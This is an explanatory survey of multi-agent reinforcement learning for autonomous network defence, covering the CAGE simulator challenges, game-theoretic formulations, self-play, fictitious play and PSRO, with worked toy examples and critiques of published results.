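# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for network defence and its safety problems

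## How defending a network becomes a learning problem

Autonomous cyber defence is the use of software agents to respond to attacks on a computer network without waiting for a human operator. After an intrusion detection system raises an alert, the agent must decide what to do about it. Over the past five years or so, reinforcement learning has become the main way to build these agents. An agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward. Large networks tend to need several defending agents, and the attacker may be learning too, so much of the current work uses multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents act, and usually learn, in one environment. Nearly all the training takes place in simulators, and it is still unclear how well a good score there predicts a defender's safety and reliability on a real network.

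Researchers in the field call the simulated attacker red, the defender blue and the ordinary user green.

### One intrusion, step by step

In *CAGE Challenge 4*, a public competition from The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), five blue agents defend a simulated military network. TTCP is a defence-research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The competition's rulebook gives a compact picture of an intrusion. Time runs in ticks, and most moves take more than one tick.

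Red begins with control of one random machine in a contractor's network that no blue agent guards. It first scans a neighbouring subnet to find out which machines answer, which takes one tick. To learn what services a chosen machine runs, red can probe quickly, in one tick with a 75% chance of raising an alert, or quietly, in three ticks with a 25% chance. It then tries an exploit, an attack on a weakness in one of those services, which takes four ticks and may fail. If the exploit works, red has limited access to the machine and spends two ticks on privilege escalation, which gives it root access, the full control of an administrator. The last step, impact, takes two more ticks and stops a service on which the network's operations depend. With no failures or interference, the whole sequence against one new machine takes ten ticks with the quick probe and twelve with the quiet one.

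Blue watches all this through alerts, and the alerts are unreliable. About 1% of the ordinary things green users do look malicious and trigger one. Users also now and then open a phishing email and hand red a fresh foothold somewhere else in the network. Blue has these answers:

| Blue action | Ticks | What it does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse | 2 | Inspects one machine for malware | Time |
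| Deploy decoy | 2 | Sets up a fake service; any exploit against it fails and raises an alert | Time |
| Remove | 3 | Stops processes that monitoring has flagged as malicious | Time |
| Restore | 5 | Returns a machine to a known good state | Time, and nobody can work on the machine meanwhile |
| Block traffic | 1 | Closes the connection between two zones | Users who need the connection lose their services |

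How long an action takes matters, because an agent that has started one cannot cancel it or begin another until it finishes. When a user cannot work on a local machine, the blue team loses one point in most zones and ten in the operational zone whose mission is under way.

Less disruptive remedies also stop working as an attack progresses. In the earlier and simpler CAGE Challenge 2, described in detail in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), Remove works only while red lacks root access. Escalation never fails there once an exploit has succeeded, so the defender can use Remove only between those two moves. After that, only Restore helps. A defender that restored every machine at every alert would make the network very hard to break into, but its users would get little work done. According to *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park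 and Kwasinski, 2026), the general difficulty is that most alerts are noise and every response has a downside, whether or not the machine was compromised.

### States, observations, actions and rewards

To hand this problem to a learning algorithm, somebody has to write it down as a repeated loop. The usual form is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, write as

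$$(S, A, P, R, \Omega, O, \gamma).$$

$S$ is the set of states. A state is everything true of the network at one moment, including which machines red controls and at what level. $A$ is the set of actions, such as "restore mail server 2". $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $R$ gives the reward, a single number at each step. $\Omega$ is the set of observations, and $O(o \mid s,a)$ is the probability of observation $o$ given state $s$ and action $a$. The defender never sees the whole state. One workstation's disk may hold a terabyte, but the agent typically receives a short list of numbers, perhaps one bit per machine to mark a detected compromise. If the defender could see the whole state, $\Omega$ and $O$ would be unnecessary and the model would be an ordinary Markov decision process.

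"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Observations seldom have this property even when states do. An alert on a file server means something different on a quiet day than it does just after three alerts on neighbouring machines, so defenders in a POMDP often benefit from some memory of past observations.

A policy, $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent turns what it observes into an action, and in current work it is usually a neural network. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

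$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1},$$

the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and matters more than it may appear to. Take a penalty of 10 that will arrive fifty steps from now. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it weighs about 6 in today's decision; with $\gamma = 0.9$ it weighs about 0.05, and an agent would have almost no reason to prevent it.

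The reward is where the designers' idea of good defence enters. CAGE Challenge 2 has a formula short enough to read whole:

$$R_{\text{blue}} = -0.1\,(H-1) - V - B - 10\,M.$$

$H$ is the number of ordinary machines on which red has root access. The formula subtracts 1 because red starts with one machine that blue can never remove it from. $V$ is the number of servers red controls. $B$ is 1 if blue has just restored a machine, and $M$ is 1 if red has just carried out an impact on the operational server. The best possible score is therefore zero, which blue gets if red never takes control of anything beyond its first machine and blue never restores a machine.

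The formula sets the relative size of each penalty. Restoring a server carries the same penalty as leaving it to red for one step, while restoring an ordinary workstation carries the same penalty as leaving it to red for ten. Restoring a workstation is therefore worthwhile only if red would have stayed longer than that or used the machine to reach something valuable. One impact carries the same penalty as ten restorations. The designers chose these ratios in advance, and the trained defender inherits them whether or not they suit a particular organisation. Hicks and colleagues, whose guidelines draw on a workshop of 25 practitioners, think the main obstacle in the field is formulating the problem, and that the choice of learning algorithm matters less.

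### From one defender to two learning sides

In the simplest version, there is one blue agent and the attacker follows a script. CAGE Challenge 2 had three such scripts. B-line uses prior knowledge of the network to take the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts without knowledge of the layout and tries to take over every machine in a subnet before moving on. Sleep does nothing, to test whether the defender can tell that there is no attack. Because a script never changes, the transition probabilities $P$ can include its moves along with disk failures and careless users, so the attacker is mathematically part of the environment.

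That simplification lets defenders improve their scores partly by recognising one of a few known opponents. Kiely and his co-authors evaluated sixteen submitted defenders and found that hierarchical designs learned the most effective strategies. A typical one contained several policies, each trained against a different attack script, and a selector that identified the script and passed control to the matching policy. Against B-line over 100 steps, a hierarchical entry with some hand-written rules averaged about −14, while two plain single-policy entries averaged about −17 and −30. These are real improvements on the task as set, but an attacker outside the known set would not match any script the selector could recognise.

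A large network strains the single-agent version in another way. Blue had 145 actions to choose from in CAGE Challenge 2. If five defenders each had that many, a central controller would face $145^5$, or about 64 billion, combinations at every step. It would also need a view of the whole network, and it would fail with the links that fed it. The alternative is a team, and the standard model of one is the decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP:

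$$(n, S, \{A_i\}, P, R, \{\Omega_i\}, \{O_i\}, \gamma).$$

The model now has $n$ agents. Each has its own actions $A_i$ and observations $\Omega_i$, but $P$ depends on what all of them do together, and they all share a single $R$. In a network, the agent guarding the headquarters sees only headquarters alerts but loses points when a server is compromised in a zone it has never seen. Palmer, Parry and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, note that the model fits decentralised defence when the defenders' objectives align perfectly.

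In *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications*, Mavroudis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) advise against machine learning of any kind where an expert can write down the right steps, and against multiple agents where the only aim is to speed up a single-agent method. They think multiple agents are most justified where networks may split apart, where the defence must keep working after losing some agents, or where sub-networks depend only weakly on each other.

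The scripted attacker is still part of the environment in a Dec-POMDP. Let it learn as well, and it needs a reward of its own. The model becomes a partially observable stochastic game (some authors write "Markov game"):

$$(n, S, \{A_i\}, P, \{R_i\}, \{\Omega_i\}, \{O_i\}, \gamma).$$

The only formal change is that each agent $i$ has its own reward $R_i$, where before all agents shared one $R$. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (Landolt, Würsch and colleagues, 2025) presents the Dec-POMDP as the special case of this game in which the rewards are joint. A POMDP has a best policy, even if nobody can compute it, but in a game the best blue policy depends on what red will do, and red's choice depends in turn on blue. The usual substitute for a best policy is an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs.

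Researchers commonly make the game zero-sum, so that red gains whatever blue loses. This keeps the mathematics tractable, but it can give the attacker odd incentives. If red's reward were the exact negative of the CAGE Challenge 2 formula, red would earn a point each time blue restored a machine, and could raise its score by provoking needless restorations. Some real attackers might want that disruption, but a thief trying to stay unnoticed would not.

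### How the agents learn

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, recurs throughout this literature. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy, and a second neural network, the critic, estimates the return from each situation. The advantage, $\hat{A}$, is the difference between the return that followed an action and the critic's estimate. Training makes an action more likely in similar situations if its advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

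One lucky episode could push the policy a long way in a bad direction, so PPO limits the size of each change. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of the action divided by the old. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big),$$

where "clip" holds $\rho$ between the two limits and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. Suppose the policy restores a suspicious server 10% of the time and restoring turns out well. The update then has no incentive to raise that probability beyond 12% before the agent gathers new experience. The "proximal" in the name refers to this habit of staying close to the previous policy.

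The easiest way to train a team is independent learning, in which each agent runs its own copy of PPO on its own observations and treats its teammates as part of the environment. This is called independent PPO (IPPO). Agents with the same kinds of observation and action can share one neural network, which gives the learner more data per update but makes the agents behave alike. Adding an identity number to each agent's observation allows some differences in behaviour. IPPO works well enough when the defenders have little need to coordinate.

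When agents do need to coordinate, the common approach is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the critic can use the simulator's full network state and every agent's observations, while each policy receives only local observations. The critic is not needed after training, and each agent can run alone in its own zone. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) is PPO in this arrangement. A central critic's advantage is clearest when a breach outside headquarters lowers the shared reward. Its input includes the breach, whereas an independent critic at headquarters lacks that information and may attribute the loss to whatever the headquarters agent was doing.

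### Why several learners break the assumption of a fixed environment

Everything in the POMDP above presumes that $P$ stays put. The agent may not know the odds, but the odds do not change while it is learning them. A second learner ends that. If agent 2 follows policy $\pi_2$, then the transition probabilities that agent 1 effectively faces are (writing policies as functions of the state, for brevity)

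$$P_1(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2).$$

The true $P$ on the right is constant, but $\pi_2$ changes with every training update, so $P_1$ changes too. This is called non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem.

Suppose two blue agents guard adjoining zones, and red tries to cross from agent 2's zone into agent 1's. Early in training, agent 2 blocks the connection only one time in ten, so agent 1 learns to spend its time placing decoys at the border. After thousands of episodes, agent 2 has learned to block nine times out of ten. Most of the decoys are now wasted effort, and agent 1's estimates of their value are out of date. As agent 1 unlearns the habit, the change in its behaviour makes agent 2's estimates out of date too.

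A learning attacker, unlike a teammate, has a reason to make a defender's task harder. If the blue defenders come to rely on decoys, the red attacker gets more reward by probing for decoys before it attacks, and training will push it to do so for as long as blue relies on them.

Exploration adds to the difficulty, because agents learn partly by trying random actions. Mavroudis and colleagues point out that if each of $n$ agents does so with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, the chance that at least one is acting at random is $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$. For five agents at 5% each, that is about 23%. A sound joint plan can therefore look bad because one agent was not following it. A central critic reduces these problems because it takes the other agents' behaviour as input, but their policies still change during training. Using a scripted attacker removes the changes caused by an attacker that also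 learns, but the defender then trains only against a script.

### Simulators, programmes and the state of the field

A reinforcement learning agent has to make many mistakes to learn. No operator would let an untrained agent restore servers at random on a working network, and nobody can produce thousands of real intrusions for it to practise on. Simulators solve both problems and are fast. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) reports 250,000 steps per second on ordinary processors for a pared-down version of its simulator, or 500 episodes of 500 steps. However, a policy trained in a simulator can fail in use because the simulated task differs from the real one, a difference known as the sim-to-real gap.

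Four simulators come up most often:

- CybORG, the open-source simulator on which the CAGE Challenges run, supports both red and blue agents; according to *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), it also has an emulated counterpart on virtual machines, whose code is closed.
- CyberBattleSim, from Microsoft, models an attacker spreading through an abstract company network; it began as a tool for training attackers, and Kunz and colleagues later added a defender that can learn.
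- PrimAITE is a training environment for defenders that came out of the British government's research programme.
- Cyberwheel builds its networks as graphs of routers, subnets and hosts from a configuration file, so that researchers can easily change their size and layout; the example in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) has one router, three subnets and five hosts.

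Defence ministries pay for much of this work. In Britain, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) from 2021 to respond to attacks on military systems that have no security staff nearby. In the United States, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments (CASTLE) in 2022. TTCP released the first of the five-nation CAGE Challenges in August 2021, the second and third during 2022, and the fourth in February 2024. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, the organisers' account of the fourth challenge by Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, has authors from Australian and British defence laboratories and from research arms of the US Army, Navy and Air Force.

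Automated response is already common in industry. It uses playbooks, which are fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known signature appears, with no person involved. Rice and colleagues, who audited the CAGE Challenge 4 benchmark, know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. They write that the evidence that one could work comes almost entirely from simulators and small emulated testbeds.

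## Attackers and defenders trained against each other

A defender trained against a scripted attacker may learn only to beat that script. One remedy is to let the attacker learn too. In self-play, attacker and defender usually start with random policies and improve by repeatedly playing against each other's current or past policies, so neither strategy has to come from an expert. Self-play had already produced strong players of board games and video games when Hammar and Stadler (2020) applied it to intrusion prevention in *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*. They believed their study was the first to use self-play in network security. Their game was small, but training did not converge in one version of it.

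### A four-node intrusion game

The network has four nodes: the attacker's own computer, a node with data the attacker wants, and two nodes in between. Each node has four defence values, one for each type of attack, and a fifth value for detection, all from 0 to 9. Each round, the defender raises one value on one node by 1, and the attacker either scans a node, which reveals its defence values, or raises the strength of one type of attack on it by 1.

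If the attack is now stronger than the matching defence, the attacker takes the node and can see its neighbours. If the attack fails, the defender detects it with a probability of one tenth of the node's detection value, so the defender detects one in five failed attacks on a node with a detection value of 2. The attacker wins by taking the data node, and the defender wins by detecting the attacker. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1.

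Hammar and Stadler set up three scenarios, all with poor detection. In the first, defences are strong but every node has one weak spot. In the second, only one of the two intermediate nodes has a weak spot. In the third, defences are weak everywhere.

They compared REINFORCE, ordinary PPO and their own variant, PPO-AR. REINFORCE is an early, simple method that makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. PPO-AR splits each decision in two, first picking a node and then picking what to do there. With four nodes and five options per node, it chooses among 4 nodes and then among 5 options, instead of among all 20 combinations at once.

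They tracked the attacker's share of wins in 100 evaluation games over 10,000 training iterations to see whether training had settled, and averaged the results of five runs with different random seeds. They began by letting only one side learn, against an opponent that followed a fixed rule. The attackers' curves flattened after about 500 iterations, and the defenders' also settled quickly. PPO-AR did best in all three scenarios. The learned policies were mostly deterministic, with one preferred action in each situation.

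When both sides learned at once with PPO-AR, the win ratio settled after roughly 1,000 iterations in the first two scenarios. In the third, it swung back and forth more widely as training went on. The policies that settled were stochastic, meaning they spread their probability over several actions in a given situation. Hammar and Stadler's explanation is that a learning opponent can find its way around a predictable defence.

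A flat win ratio is weaker evidence than it looks because it only compares the two current policies. It doesn't show how the defender would do against a new attacker trained specifically to beat it, and the paper reports no such test.

### Two servers and a cycle

A much smaller game shows how such swings can arise. Server A is worth 3 and server B is worth 1. The defender guards one server while the attacker attacks one, and the attacker gains the value of its target if the target is unguarded. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains:

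| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Guard B** | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the defender guards B. The attacker's best response is to attack A and gain 3. The defender then guards A, so the attacker switches to B and gains 1. The defender returns to guarding B, and the cycle repeats forever, because in every cell of the table one side would do better by switching.

An equilibrium therefore has to involve chance. Let $p$ be the probability that the defender guards A. Attacking A gains $3(1-p)$ on average and attacking B gains $p$. If either were larger, the attacker would always choose it and the defender would want to guard it more often, so in equilibrium the two must be equal:

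$$3(1-p) = p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

Let $q$ be the probability that the attacker attacks A. The defender loses $1-q$ on average by guarding A and $3q$ by guarding B. Setting these equal gives $q = \tfrac14$. The attacker's average gain, which is the value of the game, is 0.75. The attacker goes for B, the less valuable server, three times out of four because the defender usually guards A.

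Real learning algorithms adjust their probabilities gradually, and one might hope that small steps would stop the cycle. In this game they do not. The attacker's average gain is

$$V = 3q(1-p) + (1-q)p = 3q + p - 4pq.$$

Let both sides repeatedly shift their own probability a little in the direction that helps them, with step size $\eta$. Write $x = p - \tfrac34$ and $y = q - \tfrac14$ for their distances from equilibrium. The updates are then

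$$x \leftarrow x + 4\eta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - 4\eta x,$$

and each step multiplies $x^2 + y^2$ by $1 + 16\eta^2$. The two players circle the equilibrium and drift away from it until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. A smaller $\eta$ slows the drift without reversing it. The growing swings in the third intrusion scenario look much like this, although PPO with neural networks is far more complicated and the resemblance does not establish the cause.

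### Training against past opponents

Hammar and Stadler had expected some instability and used an opponent pool to reduce it. They saved a copy of each side's policy every 50 iterations and trained each agent against these saved opponents as well as the current one, with a sampling probability of 0.5.

The two-server game shows why training against a pool of attackers should help. Suppose the pool holds ten attackers, five that attack A and five that attack B, and the newest attacks B. A defender that trains only against the newest will guard B, and the next attacker will take A. A defender that trains against the whole pool meets the newest attacker in only a tenth of its games, so it gains little by adapting to that attacker alone. It loses 0.5 on average if it guards A and 1.5 if it guards B, so it stays at A.

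The third scenario also used the pool, but the swings still grew, so a pool is not always enough. The paper has no runs without a pool, so it is unclear how much the pool helped in the other two scenarios.

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, is a more systematic version in which each new policy is a best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. In the two-server game, each response still picks a single server, but over time the defender guards A in three quarters of the rounds and the attacker attacks it in one quarter. The equilibrium is the average over the whole history, and the latest policy on its own may be easy to beat.

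McDonald's master's thesis at the Royal Military College of Canada, *Competitive Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2023), applied fictitious play to red and blue agents in CybORG. He cut the network down to a user subnet and an operations subnet, and limited each game to 12 steps. He used the CAGE Challenge 2 scoring formula and gave red whatever blue lost, so red earned a point whenever blue restored a machine. In each generation, a new blue policy trained from scratch against all earlier red policies in equal proportion. A new red policy then trained mostly against that blue policy, with 10% of its games against older ones. After 100 generations, he repeated the procedure with the roles exchanged.

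He found a cycle much like the one with two servers. Once red has limited access to the operational server, its next step is to escalate to full control. Blue can counter by restoring the server at once. The simulator resolves blue's action first, so the escalation fails and red wastes its turn. Red can respond by never escalating and instead exploiting the server again every turn, which forces blue to keep restoring it and take a penalty each time. Any fixed rule, for either side, loses to some opponent, and the later generations learned to mix their actions at this point.

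McDonald tested the results by training four new opponents against each side's best policy. The new attackers scored at most about 5.4 points per game against the chosen defender, and the new defenders held the chosen attacker to about 4.0. He concludes that both policies closely approximate optimal play. *Finding the Optimal Security Policies for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2024), the journal version he wrote with Li and Al Mallah, also describes the behaviour as near-optimal.

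That seems somewhat generous. In a zero-sum game at equilibrium the two figures should be the same, as in the two-server game, where both are 0.75. Here they are about 1.4 points apart, so the two policies' combined distance from equilibrium must be at least that large, apart from sampling error. The thesis also plots exploitability, which is how much worse than the equilibrium value a policy does against an opponent's best response. Exploitability trends downwards for both sides, more steadily for blue. But McDonald did not know the equilibrium value, so he used the best policy from his own runs as the zero point. A late policy with a score near zero is therefore about as good as the best one he found, which may be some way from optimal.

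In a pool with equal weights, the newest opponent accounts for 10% of the training games at generation 10 but only 2% at generation 50, so new discoveries have less effect over time. Double-oracle methods avoid this by solving a small game to set each opponent's weight. A pool also prepares a defender mainly for opponents similar to those in it. *PoolFlip* (2025) compares pool training with a sequence of best responses in an abstract security game. The pool-trained defender did best against new opponents whose timing was a multiple of the timing it had trained on. The defender trained through a sequence of best responses transferred less well to unseen opponents, which the paper attributes to overfitting.

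### Cycling, overfitting, forgetting and stalling

Unstable training can have several causes, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Cycling means that both sides keep returning to strategies they had abandoned. McDonald has the best evidence for it here because he identified the moves that make up the cycle. Hammar and Stadler report an oscillating win ratio, which is consistent with cycling, but their curves do not show whether old strategies came back.

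An agent can overfit to one opponent even when that opponent never changes and no cycle occurs. In McDonald's tests, an attacker trained only against the best defender scored 5.38 against it, while an attacker from fictitious play scored 4.79. Against a defender choosing actions at random, the first attacker scored 12.24 and the fictitious-play attacker scored 15.43. *GPT-Red* (2026) found a similar pattern in self-play with language models, where attackers trained without a learning defender did worse against defenders they had not trained on.

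Forgetting means that a policy can no longer beat an opponent it once beat, because that opponent has dropped out of its training. McDonald uses rock-paper-scissors to argue that this is a risk, since a player who has drifted from rock to paper to scissors now loses to rock. A direct test would match defenders from late in ordinary self-play against saved attackers from early on. Neither McDonald nor Hammar and Stadler report such a test, so forgetting has not yet been demonstrated in these games. McDonald also uses the term for sudden drops in score in his thesis results, but these happened while an agent trained against a single fixed opponent, probably because its updates were too large.

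Finally, one side may get so far ahead that the other stops learning, as Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023) found in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*.

### Joint training in CyberBattleSim

Kunz and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender together on a CyberBattleSim network of ten nodes. The attacker earned points for progress through the network, and the defender's reward was the negative of the attacker's. The defender could reinstall machines, block traffic and stop services, but if less than 60% of the network remained available, it lost 5,000 points and the episode ended.

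The attacker learned almost nothing in the first joint training run. It averaged 6 points in 2,000 steps against the defender, and it also scored 6 on a network with no defender. An attacker choosing valid actions at random had scored 61 in episodes of only 140 steps. The trained attacker's low score therefore doesn't show that the defender was effective.

The cause was the availability rule. Early in training the defender broke it constantly, and each violation ended the episode before the attacker had seen the deeper parts of the network. By the time the defender had learned to follow the rule, the attacker was too far behind to catch up. Kunz and colleagues then kept the penalty for breaking the rule but let the episode continue. The attacker then scored about 96 against its training partner and 310 on the undefended network.

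They next asked whether joint training had produced a better defender. Their main comparison used an attacker trained alone, on an undefended network, with A2C, a relative of PPO that does not clip its updates:

| Defender | Attacker's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 320.6 | ± 34.1 |
| Trained alone | 127.1 | ± 52.1 |
| Trained jointly with a learning attacker | 98.5 | ± 22.6 |

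Either defender is far better than none. The jointly trained one has the lower average and the narrower interval, but the intervals overlap considerably, so its advantage is uncertain. The cause of any advantage is also unclear. The defender "trained alone" had practised against the attacker that chose actions at random, while the jointly trained defender faced an opponent that was both more competent and still learning. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Kunz and colleagues suggest that training against strong, previously trained attackers might work as well.

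The jointly trained defender conceded about 138 points to a PPO attacker that had trained alone and 96 to the PPO attacker it had trained with. Joint training therefore did not make the attacker more dangerous to this defender. The jointly trained attacker's general ability is hard to judge because the paper gives its score on an undefended network as 310 in one place and 118 in another, without explanation. The paper's conclusion also reports an early observation, without figures, that a defender trained against a PPO attacker can do well against that attacker but badly against one trained with A2C.

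### Defending against more than one kind of attacker

In *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2025) trained defenders against two learning attackers that had the same moves but different goals. The ransomware attacker was rewarded for controlling at least 80% of the network. The other was modelled on an advanced persistent threat (APT), a patient and well-resourced intruder, and was rewarded only for obtaining data from one valuable machine.

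Two defenders each trained against a single type of attacker. A third, called the alternating defender, faced one of the two attacker types at random in each round of training. The fourth was hierarchical, with a separate policy for each type of attacker and a manager that chose between the policies at intervals. Sensors detected 60% of malicious activity and wrongly flagged 10% of benign activity.

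In tests on random 50-node networks, the two defenders trained against both attackers did better on average than the specialists, even though they had faced each type in only about half of their training games. But all the defenders performed poorly. The hierarchical defender won 17.6% of its games and the alternating defender won 17.25%. The best result for any pairing was 31%, by the alternating defender against ransomware. No defender won more than 4.6% of its games against the APT attacker.

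The hierarchical defender's mean reward across both attackers was +383, but its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of its scores, was −370. A win was worth 5,000 points, so a small number of wins raised the mean even though the defender lost the typical game. Galinkin and colleagues attribute the low win rates partly to the imperfect sensors. The experiment supports training against varied opponents, but the defender lost more than 95% of its games against one of its two training opponents, so it is not agnostic about attackers in any useful sense.

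### Whether the attacker has to learn

McDonald's main argument for a learning attacker is that a scripted one almost certainly plays badly in some situations, and a defender trained against it will come to depend on those mistakes. Hammar and Stadler saw policies change from deterministic against fixed opponents to stochastic against learning ones, which supports his argument. A human attacker who can watch how a network responds could exploit a defender that always responds the same way.

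Varied scripts may be enough, and they require much less training. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) still trains its defender in CAGE Challenge 2 against a scripted attacker, which switches at random between two sets of targets. Training takes 500,000 steps. In McDonald's experiment, a single generation needed at least 3 million steps for the two sides together, and one run had 100 generations. That run took about 600 times as many steps, though the comparison is rough because the networks differ. Each generation took about half an hour on one workstation, or some 50 hours for the run. That is practical for a handful of machines and 12-step games, but McDonald warns that equal sampling from the pool may become infeasible in more complex scenarios.

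A defender prepared for the worst case can also do worse against ordinary attackers. In the two-server game, the equilibrium defender loses 0.75 on average whatever the attacker does. If real attackers go for the valuable server, A, 90% of the time, a defender that always guards A loses only 0.1 on average. But it loses 1 if the attackers notice and switch to B. Which defender is better depends on how quickly attackers adapt to a particular defence, which none of these simulations measures.

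A learning attacker may also come to depend on features of the simulator that real intrusions lack. McDonald's agents relied on the order in which CybORG resolves actions and on knowing exactly when the game would end. More training would only have made them better at using these features.

It seems fairly simple to settle by experiment whether a defender must train against an attacker that is learning at the same time, or whether a variety of attackers is enough. Two defenders would get the same amount of training, one against a learning attacker and the other against a broad set of fixed but competent ones, and both would then be tested against attackers that neither had met. The comparisons by Kunz and colleagues and Galinkin and colleagues each cover part of this. Until someone runs the full experiment, the case for variety in training is stronger than the case that the attacker must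 also be learning.

Self-play also produces a trained attacker. In *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents*, Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023) at Canada's defence research agency argue that a strong defender requires an intelligent adversary. They want the attacker itself, as a deployable red agent for testing networks and training defenders. Human red teams need years of training, and their exercises take weeks or months to prepare and run. An automated attacker could make such tests much more frequent, but it could also help someone break into a network without authorisation.

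How serious this is depends on the simulator. McDonald's attacker selects abstract moves such as "exploit this host", and its neural network fits only one network layout, so it would be useless against a real organisation. Li and colleagues build their simulator from data recorded on an emulated network, where the agent acts through CALDERA, a real tool for imitating attackers. Agents trained in the simulator can then carry out the attack on the emulated network. This realism makes the attacker more useful both for training defenders and for attacking real networks, and the two are hard to separate. For now, changes to the network offer some protection. With the most detailed form of input, the trained attacker failed when the number of hosts changed or when it discovered them in a different order. The researchers regard this as a defect, and much of their paper is about removing it.

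## Training towards an equilibrium

The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, solves a small game after each round of training to decide how much weight to give each past opponent, whereas fictitious play weights them all equally. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a version of the double oracle that trains each new policy with reinforcement learning. This approach is attractive for network defence because, under certain conditions, it guarantees that the final defender does as well as any defender can against its worst-case attacker. The experiments with trained agents do not fully meet those conditions, which limits what can be concluded from their scores.

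### One round at a time

Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, break each round into three steps:

1. Solve the restricted game. Each side has a short list of policies, and a table holds the average payoff of every pairing. A solver finds the equilibrium of that table, which is a mixture of policies for each side.
2. Find a best response for each side, out of all possible policies, to the other side's mixture.
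3. Add any best response that is not yet on the list, and repeat. If neither side has anything to add, stop.

The two-server game is small enough to work through by hand. The defender's list starts with only "guard A", and the attacker's list starts with only "attack A".

| Round | Defender's list | Attacker's list | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guard A | Attack A | Attacker gains 0 | Attack B, which would gain 1 |
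| 2 | Guard A | Attack A, attack B | Attacker plays B and gains 1 | Guard B, which would lose 0 |
| 3 | Guard A, guard B | Attack A, attack B | Guard A ¾ of the time, attack A ¼ of the time; attacker gains 0.75 | None |

Simple best responses cycled in this game. This method keeps the old strategies on the lists, so it reaches the mixture in the third round and the cycling stops.

With only two strategies a side, the loop had to list every strategy in the game. If we add a third server, C, worth 0.1, attacking it gains at most 0.1. The attacker already gets 0.75 from the mixture, so the loop never adds "attack C" or "guard C" to the list. Leaving out such strategies saves work in network defence, where a defender has a huge number of possible policies but the equilibrium may need only a few of them.

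In a game with finitely many strategies, the loop always converges to an equilibrium. Every round except the last adds at least one new strategy, so the loop must end. When it ends, neither side has a better reply among all its strategies, which is what defines an equilibrium. The proof assumes that the best responses are exact.

In PSRO, step 2 is a training run. The opponent's mixture stays fixed during the run, so the opponent is again part of the environment and the moving-target problem disappears until the next round. If step 1 gave equal weight to every policy on the list, the loop would be close to McDonald's fictitious play. *PoolFlip* also uses PSRO in its abstract security game, with responses trained by PPO.

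### Measuring how exploitable a defender is

Let $L(\pi_B, \pi_R)$ be blue's average loss when blue plays $\pi_B$ and red plays $\pi_R$, and let $v$ be the value of the game. Blue's exploitability is

$$e(\pi_B) = \max_{\pi_R} L(\pi_B, \pi_R) - v.$$

In the two-server game, $v$ is 0.75. A defender that always guards A loses 1 to an attacker who goes for B, so its exploitability is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$. A defender that always guards B loses 3 to an attacker who goes for A, so its exploitability is 2.25. The equilibrium mixture loses 0.75 whatever the attacker does, so its exploitability is 0.

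Nobody knows $v$ for a realistic network. One way round this is to take a pair of policies and add up what each side could gain by switching to its best response. The unknown value cancels, because

$$e(\pi_B) + e(\pi_R) = \max_{\pi_R'} L(\pi_B, \pi_R') - \min_{\pi_B'} L(\pi_B', \pi_R).$$

For "guard A" against "attack B", red would gain nothing by switching and blue could gain 1, so the sum is 1. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) uses the larger of the two gains instead of the sum. Published exploitability figures are therefore not always comparable, and their reward scales also differ.

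### Faster responses in the British programme

BAE Systems, the British defence company, brought double oracle into the ARCD programme. Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, use it both to train defenders and to evaluate them. They describe the repeated best responses as computationally expensive for cyber agents. They add a kind of reward shaping that speeds up each training run, and they let several learning algorithms supply responses.

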